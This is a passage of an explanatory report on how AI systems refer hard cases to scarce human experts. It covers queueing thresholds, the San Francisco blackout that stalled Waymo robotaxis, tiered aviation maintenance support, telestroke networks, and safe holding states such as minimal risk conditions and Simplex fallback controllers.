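| Best current estimate | yes | 2,237 |
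| Agreement taken at face value | yes | 2,579 |
| Pessimistic, smaller margin | no | 5,248 |
| Pessimistic | no | 7,611 |

The rules that ignored the queue kept sending questions until it was full. When the experts were slower, the queue was full 41–56% of the time. The results of the rule that acted on the best current estimate depended on luck. In one of the nine combinations of model and question set, its extra loss ranged from 11 to 10,658 across 100 runs, and the runs that referred fewer questions did worse.

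The advantage was smaller under easier conditions. Considering the queue made no difference when experts answered every question before the next one arrived, and little difference on school mathematics, where Qwen3-4B was right 95% of the time and rarely needed an expert. On competition mathematics, taking agreement at face value had an extra cost of 232, compared with 424 for KL-PBD, because agreement there predicted accuracy fairly well. The simulation left out surges, since questions arrived at a steady rate and each was independent of the last.

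### Three other ways to ration expert time

Montanari and colleagues reduce the load before it reaches the queue. Their chatbot can put more or less effort into a request, at a cost, and more effort makes it likelier to resolve the request. The policy chooses more effort when the human queue is long. This works only if the requests left over at full effort fit into the human's time:

Σₖ λₖ(1 − pₖ) / μₖ ≤ 1

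Here λₖ is the rate at which requests of type k arrive, pₖ is the chance that the chatbot resolves one at full effort, and μₖ is the rate at which the human resolves them. Suppose one request arrives each minute, the chatbot resolves at most 90%, and the others take the human 15 minutes each. The total is 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 minutes of human work arriving every minute, so the backlog will grow under any policy.

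Montanari and colleagues' system makes optimistic estimates of the chatbot's ability, whereas KL-PBD makes pessimistic ones. This is because, in their model, a failed chatbot leaves the request visibly unresolved, so the system learns by trying automation. When wrong answers look the same as right ones, a system can learn only by referring requests to experts. Montanari and colleagues tested their policy in simulations on invented data.

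In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) give each person or model a fixed share of the tasks. They prove that the best policy subtracts each one's shadow price, a constant, from its expected accuracy on a task, then picks the highest result. This reserves the specialist's limited time for the tasks where it improves accuracy most. Suppose the specialist's shadow price is 10 percentage points and the AI's is zero. If the specialist is 95% accurate on one alarm and the AI 90%, the AI keeps it. If they are 80% and 60% accurate on another, the specialist gets it, despite being less likely to be right about it than about the first.

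The shadow prices are unknown at first, so the system keeps a running count of how far each person or model has exceeded the agreed share, and makes a larger deduction as the count rises. In tests with simulated agents, recorded answers from human annotators, trained classifiers and language models, this method did better than assigning tasks at random in the same proportions. However, the limit is a share of tasks rather than a number per hour, so if the specialists' share is 6.4% and the number of alarms doubles during a storm, the number of referrals doubles too.

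A third approach takes account of how tired the expert is. In the system that Mou and colleagues studied, the expert's accuracy varied with the time of day. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) make it depend on how many cases the AI has already referred, so each referral makes the expert less reliable on later ones. They mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when the usual load was 50.

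One of their simulated experts starts a session at 90% accuracy, warms up to 100%, then tires and falls towards 70%. On the wind farm, with a consultation costing 60, the threshold for referring an alarm to this expert would be 2% at the peak and nearly 32% at the end. Their method learns when to use the expert while keeping the number of referrals between a lower and an upper limit. On four sets of images, it was more accurate than earlier methods at every level of coverage, including for experts whose pattern of fatigue was not in its training data.

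All the experts were simulated from such curves. The simulation also treats every case as equally tiring and allows no recovery within a session. Someone who answers three referrals a week is unlikely to tire in this way, so the method suits a radiologist's reading list better than a specialist on call. It may partly suit an expert whose queue has suddenly filled up.

### The San Francisco blackout

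On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing, a precaution the company introduced when its fleet was smaller.

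Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Early on, most managed without help. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the city's supervisors at a hearing on 2 March 2026 that as the outage lasted into the evening, more cars sent requests and the answers took longer. Some cars then stood still at intersections, which added to the congestion, Jain said, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

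Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, each of which lasted at least two minutes, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., so some must have stalled more than once. Both KQED and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, refer to more than 1,500 stalled vehicles, which seems to confuse stops with cars.

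People had to retrieve the cars at least 63 times, and in at least two of those cases first responders moved them. SFCTA reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters heading to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the blackout.

The city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, contacted Waymo's executives directly and got through almost immediately. A state law requires companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds, and Waymo had to comply by 1 July 2026.

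Waymo paused its service on Saturday evening, directed the cars to pull over, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. Waymo's representatives said at the hearing that the company had wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that the utility had been too optimistic about when power would return.

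Waymo then sent its whole fleet an update that gives the cars information about regional outages so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. It also revised its emergency procedures, gave hotline staff more training, introduced a form of triage for operational problems and improved its ability to add staff during major incidents. At the hearing, its representatives would not tell the supervisors how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic or how many extra staff the company had hired. At a meeting in January, a Waymo representative had told the state regulator that stalled cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances" (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) covers the meeting).

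### When everyone asks at once

Two months after the blackout, Waymo reported having about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles, which looks adequate for an ordinary day. The fleet provided more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 an hour for each assistant. The rate of help requests is not public, but if the average ride led to one request that took a minute, the assistants would be busy a little over half the time, and with a team that large, almost no car would have to wait.

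Even the blackout's average load looks manageable. The 7,000 crossings over 11 hours came to about 11 a minute. If each had produced a one-minute request, 11 assistants could just have kept up. We don't know how many were on duty that evening, but the total number of crossings alone can't explain the backlog.

The formulas for waiting times assume that requests arrive independently, but in a blackout hundreds of cars meet the same problem together. If all 800 cars had asked for help at the same moment, and 70 assistants had dropped everything else to give each a one-minute answer, the last car would have waited more than ten minutes. A large team therefore helps much less when requests share a cause than when independent requests happen to coincide.

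Stalled cars can also generate more requests for help. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed in images of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. A car stuck behind another may request help even though no advice can free it until the first car moves. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculates that poor systems for sorting and reassigning requests may have caused longer delays than the shortage of assistants alone would have. He also considers whether the cars lost wireless communications or rejected the advice. Waymo's later account supports the backlog as the main cause.

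The same thing could happen on the wind farm. Suppose the AI normally refers 38 alarms a day, and once a month a faulty software update makes 60 turbines raise an unfamiliar alarm at the same moment. Averaged over the month, this adds only three referrals a day, and the formula gives an average wait of about ten minutes, so a manager who looks at monthly averages would conclude that the specialists have plenty of time. But on the day of the update, the 60 alarms need seven and a half hours of both specialists' time. Ordinary referrals keep arriving at 4.7 an hour, so the specialists can work through only 3.3 of the extra alarms an hour, and the backlog takes about 18 working hours to clear.

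### Getting through a surge

The most effective remedy is to group requests that stem from the same problem. If the wind farm's software detected that the 60 alarms began together and followed the same update, it could present them as a single case. One specialist might need 15 minutes to find the fault. The two specialists could then divide the turbines between them and spend a minute on each, checking that the diagnosis fits. That would take about 45 minutes instead of seven and a half hours.

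Waymo's update for regional outages replaces many separate confirmations with a single decision about how cars should behave during a blackout. The update was possible because the cars already had a rule for dark traffic signals, so many of the requests may have been false referrals. A queue-aware threshold would have had a similar effect, because the cars would have requested help less readily as the backlog grew.

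Both remedies are risky when the shared cause has also made the AI less reliable. With the faulty update, a queue-aware rule that treated the alarms as independent would let the AI settle more of them alone when its diagnoses were worst. A shared answer also spreads any mistake to every case in the group. An expert who errs 5% of the time would get about three of 60 separate cases wrong, but if the cases were grouped, would have a 5% chance of getting all 60 wrong. Having a second person check an answer that will apply to many cases is therefore worthwhile, as is letting each system reject the answer if local conditions differ, for example because a police officer is directing traffic at one of the dark intersections.

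Triage reorders the queue without shortening it. A car in the path of an ambulance should get an answer before one that has stopped beside the kerb, and in a jam, experts may need to free the car at the front first. Setting these priorities requires information about what each car is blocking. Smith points out that this is difficult for companies that treat each vehicle independently.

Extra staff shorten a backlog more than proportionally, because all their work goes towards clearing it. If the wind farm could call in two more specialists for its bad day, capacity would double from eight cases an hour to 16, but the capacity left over for the backlog would rise from 3.3 to 11.3. The backlog would clear in a little over five hours instead of 18. Such specialists are hard to find at short notice. Waymo told the supervisors that it can increase the number of assistants as demand rises. Another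 idea raised at the hearing was to pay workers from companies such as DoorDash, a delivery service, to help stalled cars. That might free a blocked lane, but it would not deal with the cars' requests for guidance.

A fleet-wide pause stops new requests at their source. It works best before the queue is long, because cars that have already stalled still need help and passengers still need to get out somewhere safe. Stopping can itself be dangerous, so a pause has to include a plan for where the cars will go. Companies could decide in advance what triggers a pause, for example a backlog that the assistants on duty could not clear within five minutes. Staff would then not have to guess how long an emergency will last, as Waymo's did when they relied on the utility's estimates.

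A deliberate flood of requests would have the same effect as a blackout. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes giving each verified sender a limited allowance of direct requests to human reviewers and imposing a cost on any further requests.

A shared cause can also exhaust resources other than experts. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars were stranded in heavy traffic in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). Remote assistance may not have been a factor. Advice cannot move a car with a flat battery, and the tow trucks had to get through the same traffic. Mayor Lurie then asked California's transportation secretary for statewide rules on driverless cars during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo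 meltdown*, 2026).

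## Routing cases through tiers of technical support

Maintenance organisations protect their rarest specialists by having other staff try to solve problems first. An airline's technicians work from the manufacturer's manuals. If the manuals don't settle a problem, the technicians call the airline's maintenance control centre. Its staff help them trace the fault and decide whether to repair it now or defer the repair, if the rules let the aircraft fly with the fault. They can also bring in the airline's engineers. Problems that remain unsolved go to the manufacturer's engineers.

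Airbus receives 100,000 service requests a year, of which about 90% are routine, according to AIN (2025). The rest, about 27 a day, go to a team that works around the clock on urgent cases such as "aircraft on ground" (AOG), the industry's term for an aircraft that needs repair before it can fly. The team responds to these within five hours. Airbus' *Aircraft On Ground* describes how the company assembles specialists for each critical event and stays with the case until the aircraft is back in normal operation.

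Boeing's operations centre has used a similar arrangement. *Airliner Repair, 24/7*, in Air & Space Magazine, describes how controllers question the airline by telephone to find out how urgent the case is and whether the airline wants a permanent repair or a temporary fix to get the aircraft home. Engineers with broad experience then look for a solution. Structural damage, which accounts for 60% of the calls, usually requires specialised engineers (the centre's manager calls them "the brain surgeons") from elsewhere in the company.

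Boeing's centre counts a case as AOG if it needs a response in less than 24 hours. Embraer, a smaller manufacturer, said in AviationPros' *Time is Money* that it could provide a technical disposition for 90% of inquiries within 90 minutes. A disposition is an engineer's decision on what to do about a defect, so the time taken to provide one is a stricter measure than the time to a first response.

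### One grounded aircraft

The US Air Force publishes its procedure in enough detail to trace a single case through it. In an invented example, a message on a transport aircraft indicates a faulty flap sensor. The technician follows the manual, opens a panel and finds that the sensor works but its bracket has cracked. The crack is longer than the manual allows, and the manual gives no repair for it. The technician has no authority to improvise a repair, so the aircraft stays on the ground and the unit requests engineering help. Air Force Materiel Command's *Engineering Technical Assistance Request (ETAR) Process* (2022) specifies who does what next.

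An initiator, who should have training or experience in the process, writes the request after checking that no existing technical data covers the problem. The initiator includes the aircraft's tail number, the part number and the exact position and size of the crack, adds photographs or sketches where they help, and recommends a solution.

A validator then checks the technical data again. If the answer is there, the validator returns the request and helps the initiator solve the problem, so the engineers never see it. Otherwise, the validator makes sure the description is accurate and clear, and sends the request to the engineering office responsible for that aircraft.

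A disposition engineer at that office decides whether to repair the bracket, rework it, use it as is or condemn it. The engineer must reject an incomplete request and explain why. The engineer consults rarer specialists only for certain problems. For example, if the bracket is part of a fatigue-critical structure, the engineer must contact the manager responsible for the aircraft's structural integrity. The engineer then writes step-by-step instructions that take into account what the unit can do.

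An engineer other than the one who wrote the instructions must check and approve them. Anything beyond that engineer's written authority goes to the chief engineer. The initiator can still reject the instructions if the unit cannot carry them out. The request is closed once the initiator and either a supervisor or a quality inspector have accepted the instructions.

Because the crack has stopped work on the aircraft, the engineers have seven days to provide approved instructions. The limit is 21 days for a routine request and four hours for an emergency. Engineers who need longer must phone and e-mail the unit with their plan and an expected date.

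It is harder to find out how much these reviews delay aircraft in practice. Air Force Materiel Command requires monthly figures on how long each stage of a request takes. But according to a government audit quoted in Sandboxx's *Air Force underestimates aircraft maintenance delays, government watchdog finds*, the Air Force's system for tracking the causes of delays at its repair depots has no category for unplanned work, including the engineering reviews that such work requires.

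The procedure also reduces future requests. The U.S. Air Force's *Maintenance Assistance* (2022) requires the chief engineer to make sure that answers engineers give repeatedly are considered for the manuals. If the bracket repair goes into the manual, a technician can fix the next bracket without asking anybody.

### What tiers save and what they cost

Suppose 1,000 faults reach an organisation with two tiers below its specialists, and each tier resolves 80% of what it receives. The technicians settle 800 faults, the control centre settles 160 of the other 200, and 40 faults, or 4%, reach the specialists. In general, the share that reaches them is

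(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the shares that the technicians and the control centre resolve.

A rate of 80% is optimistic for the control centre, because the technicians have already dealt with the easy faults. If the centre resolved only half of the faults it received, 100 would reach the specialists. Small changes in the lower tiers' rates also have a large effect on the specialists' workload. If both rates fell from 80% to 70%, for example because the airline bought an unfamiliar type of aircraft, the specialists would get 90 faults instead of 40.

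Tiers also add delay, mostly to the hardest cases. If the technicians spend half an hour on each fault and the control centre spends two hours on each one passed to it, the average over all 1,000 faults is 54 minutes. But the 40 hardest each take two and a half hours to reach a specialist. Information can also be lost at each handover. If an important detail is lost in one handover out of ten, 19% of the faults that reach the specialists after two handovers will be missing at least one.

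Faults that a lower tier wrongly closes may be a bigger problem, because they never reach a specialist. If 5% of their 960 closures are wrong, the two lower tiers wrongly close 48 faults, more than the 40 they pass on. People in these tiers therefore need to recognise the limits of their competence, just as an AI system does.

### One neurologist for many hospitals

Stroke care has a similar shortage of specialists but much less time. In an ischaemic stroke, a blockage cuts off blood to part of the brain. A clot-dissolving drug can restore the flow, but it can also cause bleeding, and many hospitals have no stroke specialist to advise whether to use it. Telestroke services connect these hospitals to a remote neurologist, who can examine the patient by video and look at brain scans.

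The median stroke telemedicine network has nine hospitals, according to *Telemedicine networks for acute stroke*, a survey of 85 networks around the world. In the Australian state of Victoria, 12 neurologists cover 16 hospitals day and night (*Integrating acute stroke telemedicine consultations into specialists' usual practice*).

Even short delays in treating a stroke matter. *Door-to-Needle Optimization in Acute Ischemic Stroke* cites an estimate that a typical stroke in a large vessel destroys 1.9 million neurons a minute. In pooled trials, the drug raised the odds of a good outcome by about 75% when patients received it within three hours, but by only 26% when they received it between three and four and a half hours.

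Stamm, Whitney and colleagues (2025), in *Telestroke and Timely Treatment and Outcomes in Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke*, compared 785 patients who were assessed by a remote specialist with 2,251 who were not. All were potentially eligible for the drug and went to Michigan hospitals in 2022 or 2023.

| | Telestroke | No telestroke |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who received the drug | 55.5% | 55.0% |
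| Median time from arrival to drug | 53 minutes | 46 minutes |
| Treated patients who received it within 60 minutes | 60.3% | 72.3% |
| Median time before transfer to another hospital | 166 minutes | 150 minutes |

After adjustment for differences between patients and hospitals, telestroke patients had 61% higher odds of receiving the drug but got it 6.6 minutes later. They were about as likely to go home or to walk independently when they left hospital, although the study may have missed small differences.

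More than half of the patients without telestroke were at comprehensive stroke centres, which have their own specialists. A small hospital without telestroke often has no neurologist at all. *Reperfusion Treatment and Stroke Outcomes in Hospitals With Telestroke Capacity* (2021) comes closer to comparing a remote neurologist with none. It matched 76,636 patients at American hospitals that had telestroke with the same number at similar hospitals that did not, none of which had local stroke expertise. At the telestroke hospitals, 6.8% of patients received treatment to restore blood flow and 13.1% died within 30 days, compared with 6.0% and 13.6% at the others. Neither study was randomised, so unmeasured differences between hospitals could explain some of these results. Together, the studies suggest that getting help from a remote expert is slower than from one on site, but better than having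 no expert.

The delay may be avoidable. Sood, Annoni and colleagues (2021), in *Distance Neurological Supervision Using Telestroke Does Not Increase Door-to-Needle Time*, found no slowdown at two Swiss stroke units. Stamm and colleagues cite an earlier study of one American network in which the main obstacle to fast treatment was the time between the patient's arrival and the request for a consultation, which a faster neurologist would not have shortened.

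Warning the next tier early can shorten the wait. Ambulance crews often tell a hospital that a stroke patient is on the way, but Stamm and colleagues note that this warning does not normally reach the remote neurologist. *Team Prenotification Reduces Procedure Times for Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke* reports that, in a network around Dresden, an advance call to the team that removes clots through a catheter shortened procedures for transferred patients. Boeing similarly puts a survey team on standby while its engineers are still discussing the damage. An AI system could also alert a specialist as soon as a referral looks likely, though too many false warnings would waste specialists' time.

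### When a case should skip a tier

Some cases should go straight to the specialist. A lower tier is worth trying if

r(C + dT) > k + dt

Here r is the chance that the tier resolves the case, and k and t are the cost and time of trying. C and T are the cost and time of going to the specialist, including any wait, and d is the cost of each hour of delay. The left side is the expected saving from not needing the specialist, and the right side is the total cost of trying. The rule assumes that the tier and the specialist would give equally good answers.

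Suppose the control centre costs 50 and takes an hour, while the specialist costs 300 and takes two hours. If delay costs 11 an hour, the control centre is worth trying first when it has at least a 19% chance of success. If delay costs 1,000 an hour, perhaps because passengers are already on board, it needs at least a 46% chance. When the cost of delay far outweighs the other costs, a tier that is slower than the specialist is never worth trying first.

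An Arizona telestroke trial removed a tier for this reason. According to *Stroke Telemedicine for Arizona Rural Residents, the Legacy Telestroke Study*, the trial's hotline connected hospitals to the pager or phone of the neurologist on call, with no switchboard operator in between. The neurologist had to respond by phone within 10 minutes and by video within 20. If the neurologist missed the 10-minute limit, the hospital called again or went through the main switchboard.

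A fast route needs limits, or everybody will use it. The U.S. Air Force reserves its emergency telephone requests for missions directed by the president and for immediate risks to people or equipment. The call saves time by letting the unit file the required full request afterwards, but the chief engineer or a delegate must still approve the answer. If even four hours is too long, for example because troops are in imminent danger, the commander of the maintenance group can use battle-damage procedures, which may leave the aircraft only partly capable.

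A case should also skip any tier that cannot solve it. If the wind farm's AI receives an alarm from a gearbox model that the manuals don't cover, sending the alarm to technicians who rely on those manuals would waste time.

### Where an AI system fits

An AI system that takes over front-line support may do little to reduce the specialists' workload. Suppose an AI settles 500 of the 1,000 faults, all of them among the 800 that the technicians could have settled anyway. The technicians then have 500 fewer faults, but the control centre still gets 200 and the specialists still get 40. If the AI instead helped the control centre resolve 90% of its cases rather than 80%, only 20 would reach the specialists. An organisation that is short of specialists should therefore judge an AI by how many cases it keeps from reaching them, rather than by the total it settles.

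An AI system could do much of the work in the middle tier. In the Air Force procedure, it could search the manuals and earlier requests, check that a request is complete, find the responsible office and draft a disposition. Most mistakes at this stage would mainly cause delay, because an engineer still decides. Wrongly telling a technician that the manual already covers the problem is more serious, because the case may then never reach an engineer. The AI should therefore quote the passage it relies on, and the technician should be able to insist that an engineer review the case.

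In one Arizona telestroke network, a specialist nurse practitioner filled a similar role, on call for one week a month. The nurse phoned the hospital to check that the patient was eligible for a video consultation, then took the medical history and examined the patient by video (*Vascular Neurology Nurse Practitioner Provision of Telemedicine Consultations*). An AI system could collect much of the same history, though somebody at the bedside would have to help with the examination.

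Organisations already using AI give it very different amounts of authority. In the German breast-screening programme, radiologists still read every mammogram, so the AI improved detection without removing a tier of work. Waymo's cars are the first tier and resolve nearly all cases themselves, with remote assistants as the next tier.

### Finding the right specialist

A referral sent to the wrong specialist takes up that person's time and then has to wait again. But matching cases to specialists splits the queue. On the wind farm, at 4.7 referrals an hour, this would lengthen the average wait from eight minutes to 21. An hour's wait costs 11 and a wrong diagnosis costs 3,000, so matching would be worthwhile at that load if it made the specialists only about 0.1 percentage points more accurate. At 7.6 referrals an hour, it would need to add 0.9 points. If an hour's wait cost 1,000, matching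 would need to add about 7.5 points even at the lower load, so the alarm should usually go to whoever is free.

An AI system could try to learn from past cases who is best at what, but there are few such cases for rare specialists. The Air Force instead relies on written authority. A chief engineer's delegation letter lists the specific tasks that an engineer may decide, and the command requires regular reviews of these letters. Chief engineers typically delegate tasks that have negligible safety consequences or use a proven repair. An AI system could consult such a list before choosing whom to ask, since it is easier to establish who is allowed to decide than who is most often right.

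An AI that chooses a specialist by diagnosis may choose the wrong one, because it refers cases when its diagnosis is uncertain. If it mistakes the new gearbox's vibration for a loose sensor, it will send the alarm to a sensor specialist. It is safer to choose by facts that don't depend on the diagnosis. The Air Force's request form includes the part number, the tail number and a code for the affected system, which together identify the responsible office whatever the fault is.

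Some requests will still reach the wrong office. When the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies parts to the US military, asks the Air Force for engineering support, a supervisor or lead engineer has three days to check that the request has come to the right place. If it hasn't, the office must forward it with the supporting information. If nobody there can tell where it belongs, they return it to a central contact with everything they know about the right destination. An AI system needs a similar contact for cases that fit no specialist's description, or it may pass them back and forth between specialists.

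It also helps to define specialties broadly. *Extending telestroke to broader teleneurology in sparsely populated regions* describes a German network of 12 hospitals that grew out of a stroke service. Four in ten of its consultations concerned something other than a stroke. About 70% of those were still neurological problems, including epilepsy, so the hospitals had often reached the right kind of doctor without knowing what was wrong with the patient.

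## Staying safe until the expert answers

For an expert's answer to help, four periods have to fit into the time before harm occurs:

time to detect + time to wait + time to understand + time to act < time before harm

Suppose a turbine's gearbox starts to overheat and will suffer lasting damage in six hours. The AI needs ten minutes to establish that it can't explain the readings, the specialist needs 15 minutes to diagnose the fault, and shutting the turbine down takes five. That leaves five and a half hours for the queue. On an ordinary day, with 4.7 referrals an hour, the mean wait is eight minutes. At 7.6 referrals an hour, the mean wait is 2 hours 19 minutes, but under the same queueing model about one alarm in ten waits longer than five and a half hours. A safety budget should therefore use a wait that very few cases exceed, not the mean. Even with no queue, an alarm that arrives ten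 minutes before the specialists go home won't get an answer within six hours.

A car on a freeway has far less time to wait for advice. At 65 miles per hour, it covers 29 metres a second and needs about 70 metres to stop if it brakes hard. If it detects an obstacle 100 metres ahead, it must start braking within about one second. Waymo told Senator Markey that advice takes "a matter of seconds" on average to reach the car. A faster network would not solve this, because a person needs more than a second to take in an unfamiliar scene. A remote expert therefore cannot protect against a hazard like this, so developers must make the car able to handle it alone or keep the car off roads where it occurs. Waymo states that it did not design its requests for remote advice to help avoid collisions in real time.

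A safe holding state splits the budget in two:

time to detect + time to enter the holding state < time before harm

time to wait + time to understand + time to act < time the holding state can last

If the AI shuts the turbine down as soon as it detects the problem, the six-hour deadline disappears, and a long wait for the expert means losing electricity rather than a gearbox. The expert then usually has plenty of time to answer, but not unlimited time, because a turbine that stands still for weeks can develop bearing damage.

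### The minimal risk condition

For driverless vehicles, the holding state is called the minimal risk condition. SAE, the engineering society that defined the levels of driving automation, describes it as a condition to which a user or the automated system brings the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), from the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, quotes this definition as a starting point for working out what vehicles should do. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) explains the term as where a vehicle stops and what it does while stopped, and considers it ambiguous.

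How an automated vehicle should stop depends on the fault and the place. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, gives two examples. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might move to the hard shoulder, slow gently to a stop and switch on its hazard lights. A low-speed city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) might halt immediately. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* calls for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions to match different degrees of damage.

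International rules for driverless vehicles specify when a vehicle must enter such a condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. A United Nations forum approved these rules, the first global regulations for driverless systems, in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of them, Regulation 185, will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries concerned object, under the procedure in the United Nations' (2026) notification. Under proposed guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises, the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on. Possible outcomes include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot.

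### A simple controller behind a complex one

Something must trigger a holding state, and the AI may not notice that it needs one. The Simplex architecture, which the University of Illinois computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, takes that decision away from the AI. The university's *Simplicity to Control Complexity* shows its three parts: a complex subsystem that performs well but is less reliable, a simple one that performs less well but is highly reliable, and a safety check that switches from the complex one to the simple one. In a dissertation on the architecture, Crenshaw (2008) writes that the combination keeps the safety of the simple subsystem while gaining the features of the complex one.

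On a turbine, the complex subsystem might be an AI that adjusts the blades to get the most power from the wind. The simple one turns the blades out of the wind and brakes the rotor. Suppose the rotor is safe up to 20 revolutions per minute, the simple controller takes five seconds to have any effect, and a gust can add at most 0.4 revolutions per minute each second. The rotor could gain 2 revolutions per minute in that time, so the check must switch to the simple controller at 18, however well that controller works once it takes effect.

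The check compares the rotor's speed with a limit, regardless of how confident the AI is or whether the wind is unfamiliar, so it works even when every detector of unfamiliar inputs fails. But engineers must be able to express the danger as a limit on something they can measure. Rotor speed is easy to measure, whereas a gearbox that wears in an unfamiliar way may stay within every limit until it breaks.

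A simple, reliable core that protects the critical functions matters more than having several diverse versions of a system, according to *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's paper. Dividing a development budget among diverse versions can make a system either more or less reliable, so adding a second complex system would be a less dependable remedy.

Cars fit this pattern only partly. Braking in a straight line is simple, but pulling over requires the car to find the shoulder, check that it is clear and cross a lane of traffic. This relies on much of the same perception as ordinary driving, so the fallback may fail for the same reason the main system needed help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey similarly objects that companies assume a vehicle can get off the road without the advice it was waiting for.

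A system can also keep running in a reduced mode instead of stopping. The turbine could run at half power, which puts less load on the gearbox and might stretch the six hours to several days. A car could continue at lower speed or finish its trip on smaller streets. These modes are less disruptive than stopping, but the engineers have to know that the reduced mode is safer for the particular fault, which is harder when nobody has identified the fault.

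### Pausing a software agent

An agent that works only with software can usually stop without endangering anyone, but stopping at the wrong point can still cause problems. Suppose an agent is moving customer records from one database to another and stops halfway through to ask an expert a question. While it waits, half the customers are missing from each database. It should have asked before it began, or finished a batch and saved a checkpoint to resume from.

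While an agent waits for an expert, it can often keep working, but it should take only steps that it can undo without too much effort or harm. Suppose an agent is drafting a turbine repair order and finds two documents that conflict about the warranty. It can still check whether the part is in stock and write the rest of the order. It can also draft both versions of the warranty section, so that the expert only has to choose one. It should not send the order until the expert has answered.

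Some actions can be undone only for a limited time, however. If the supplier allows free cancellation until 5 p.m., an agent that reserves the part at noon has five hours to reverse the decision. If the expert hasn't answered by 4.45 p.m., the agent should cancel the reservation. Otherwise it will have made the decision it meant to leave to the expert.

### Deciding in advance which faults can wait

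Aviation has unusually detailed rules for reduced service. When an airline's maintenance control centre defers a repair, it relies on the aircraft's minimum equipment list, which specifies the items that may be out of order during a flight. The experts do most of their work before any fault occurs. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), the manufacturer proposes a master list for the aircraft type, and a board of specialists, engineers and inspectors develops it. Each airline then writes its own list, which may be stricter but not looser, and the FAA approves it.

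Each entry gives the number of that item that must work and the conditions for flying without the rest. For instance, an aircraft may fly without its de-icing equipment if it stays out of icing conditions, and without a landing light if it doesn't fly at night. The conditions must be specific. The FAA will not approve a phrase such as "may be inoperative provided procedures do not require its use", because the crew would have to work out what it means. Some entries also require a mechanic or the crew to follow a set procedure before the flight.

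Every entry also has a time limit:

| Repair category | Time allowed for the repair | Extension the airline can approve itself |
|---|---|---|
| A | stated separately for each item | none |
| B | 3 calendar days | one, of up to 3 days |
| C | 10 calendar days | one, of up to 10 days |
| D | 120 calendar days | none |

For categories B to D, the repair period excludes the day the fault is recorded. A category B fault recorded at 10 a.m. on 26 January must be repaired by the end of 29 January. An airline that grants itself an extension should tell the FAA within 24 hours, and the FAA can withdraw the privilege if the airline abuses it.

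If an item that affects airworthiness is not on the list, it must work or the aircraft may not fly. The rule therefore covers even faults that nobody foresaw. Crews must also have direct access to the list before take-off. Access by telephone, radio or data link is not acceptable, so a lost connection can't leave them without an answer.

The same format would suit an AI system. An invented list for the wind farm might begin like this:

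| Situation | What the turbine may do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| One of two vibration sensors silent | run normally if the other sensor works | 3 days |
| Unexplained vibration below the warning level | run at half power if the oil temperature is normal | 12 hours |
| Unexplained vibration above the warning level | stop | until a specialist answers |
| Anything else the AI cannot explain | stop | until a specialist answers |

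The specialists would write such a list once, when they have time, and it would cover many questions that would otherwise join their queue when they are busy. The time limits also stop a temporary arrangement from becoming permanent if nobody deals with the alarm.

The analogy has limits. A mechanic can usually tell whether an aircraft part works, whereas an AI has to recognise which row of the list applies. The FAA also warns that a failed component in one system can affect another, so two deferrals that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Most importantly, the list applies only until take-off, after which the crew has to follow the flight manual and its checklists. The strict default for unlisted faults works because the aircraft is already safe at the gate when somebody consults the list, and can stay there.

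### When nobody answers

A system that waits for an expert needs a limit on how long it waits. For the overheating gearbox, the AI might alert a second specialist if the first has not opened the case after an hour, and shut the turbine down if nobody has answered after five and a half hours. Engineers set these times by working backwards from the estimated time of damage, at six hours. The shutdown must start at least five minutes before the damage, and the engineers add a margin in case the estimate is wrong.

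The second contact should not be vulnerable to the same failure as the first. Waymo has four assistance centres, and if one has an outage, its work automatically goes to another. That protects against a fire alarm in one building but not against a failure at the vehicle's end. The San Francisco blackout also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). An event that creates many hard cases can also cut off the people who could resolve them, so a system should never treat the lack of a reply as approval.

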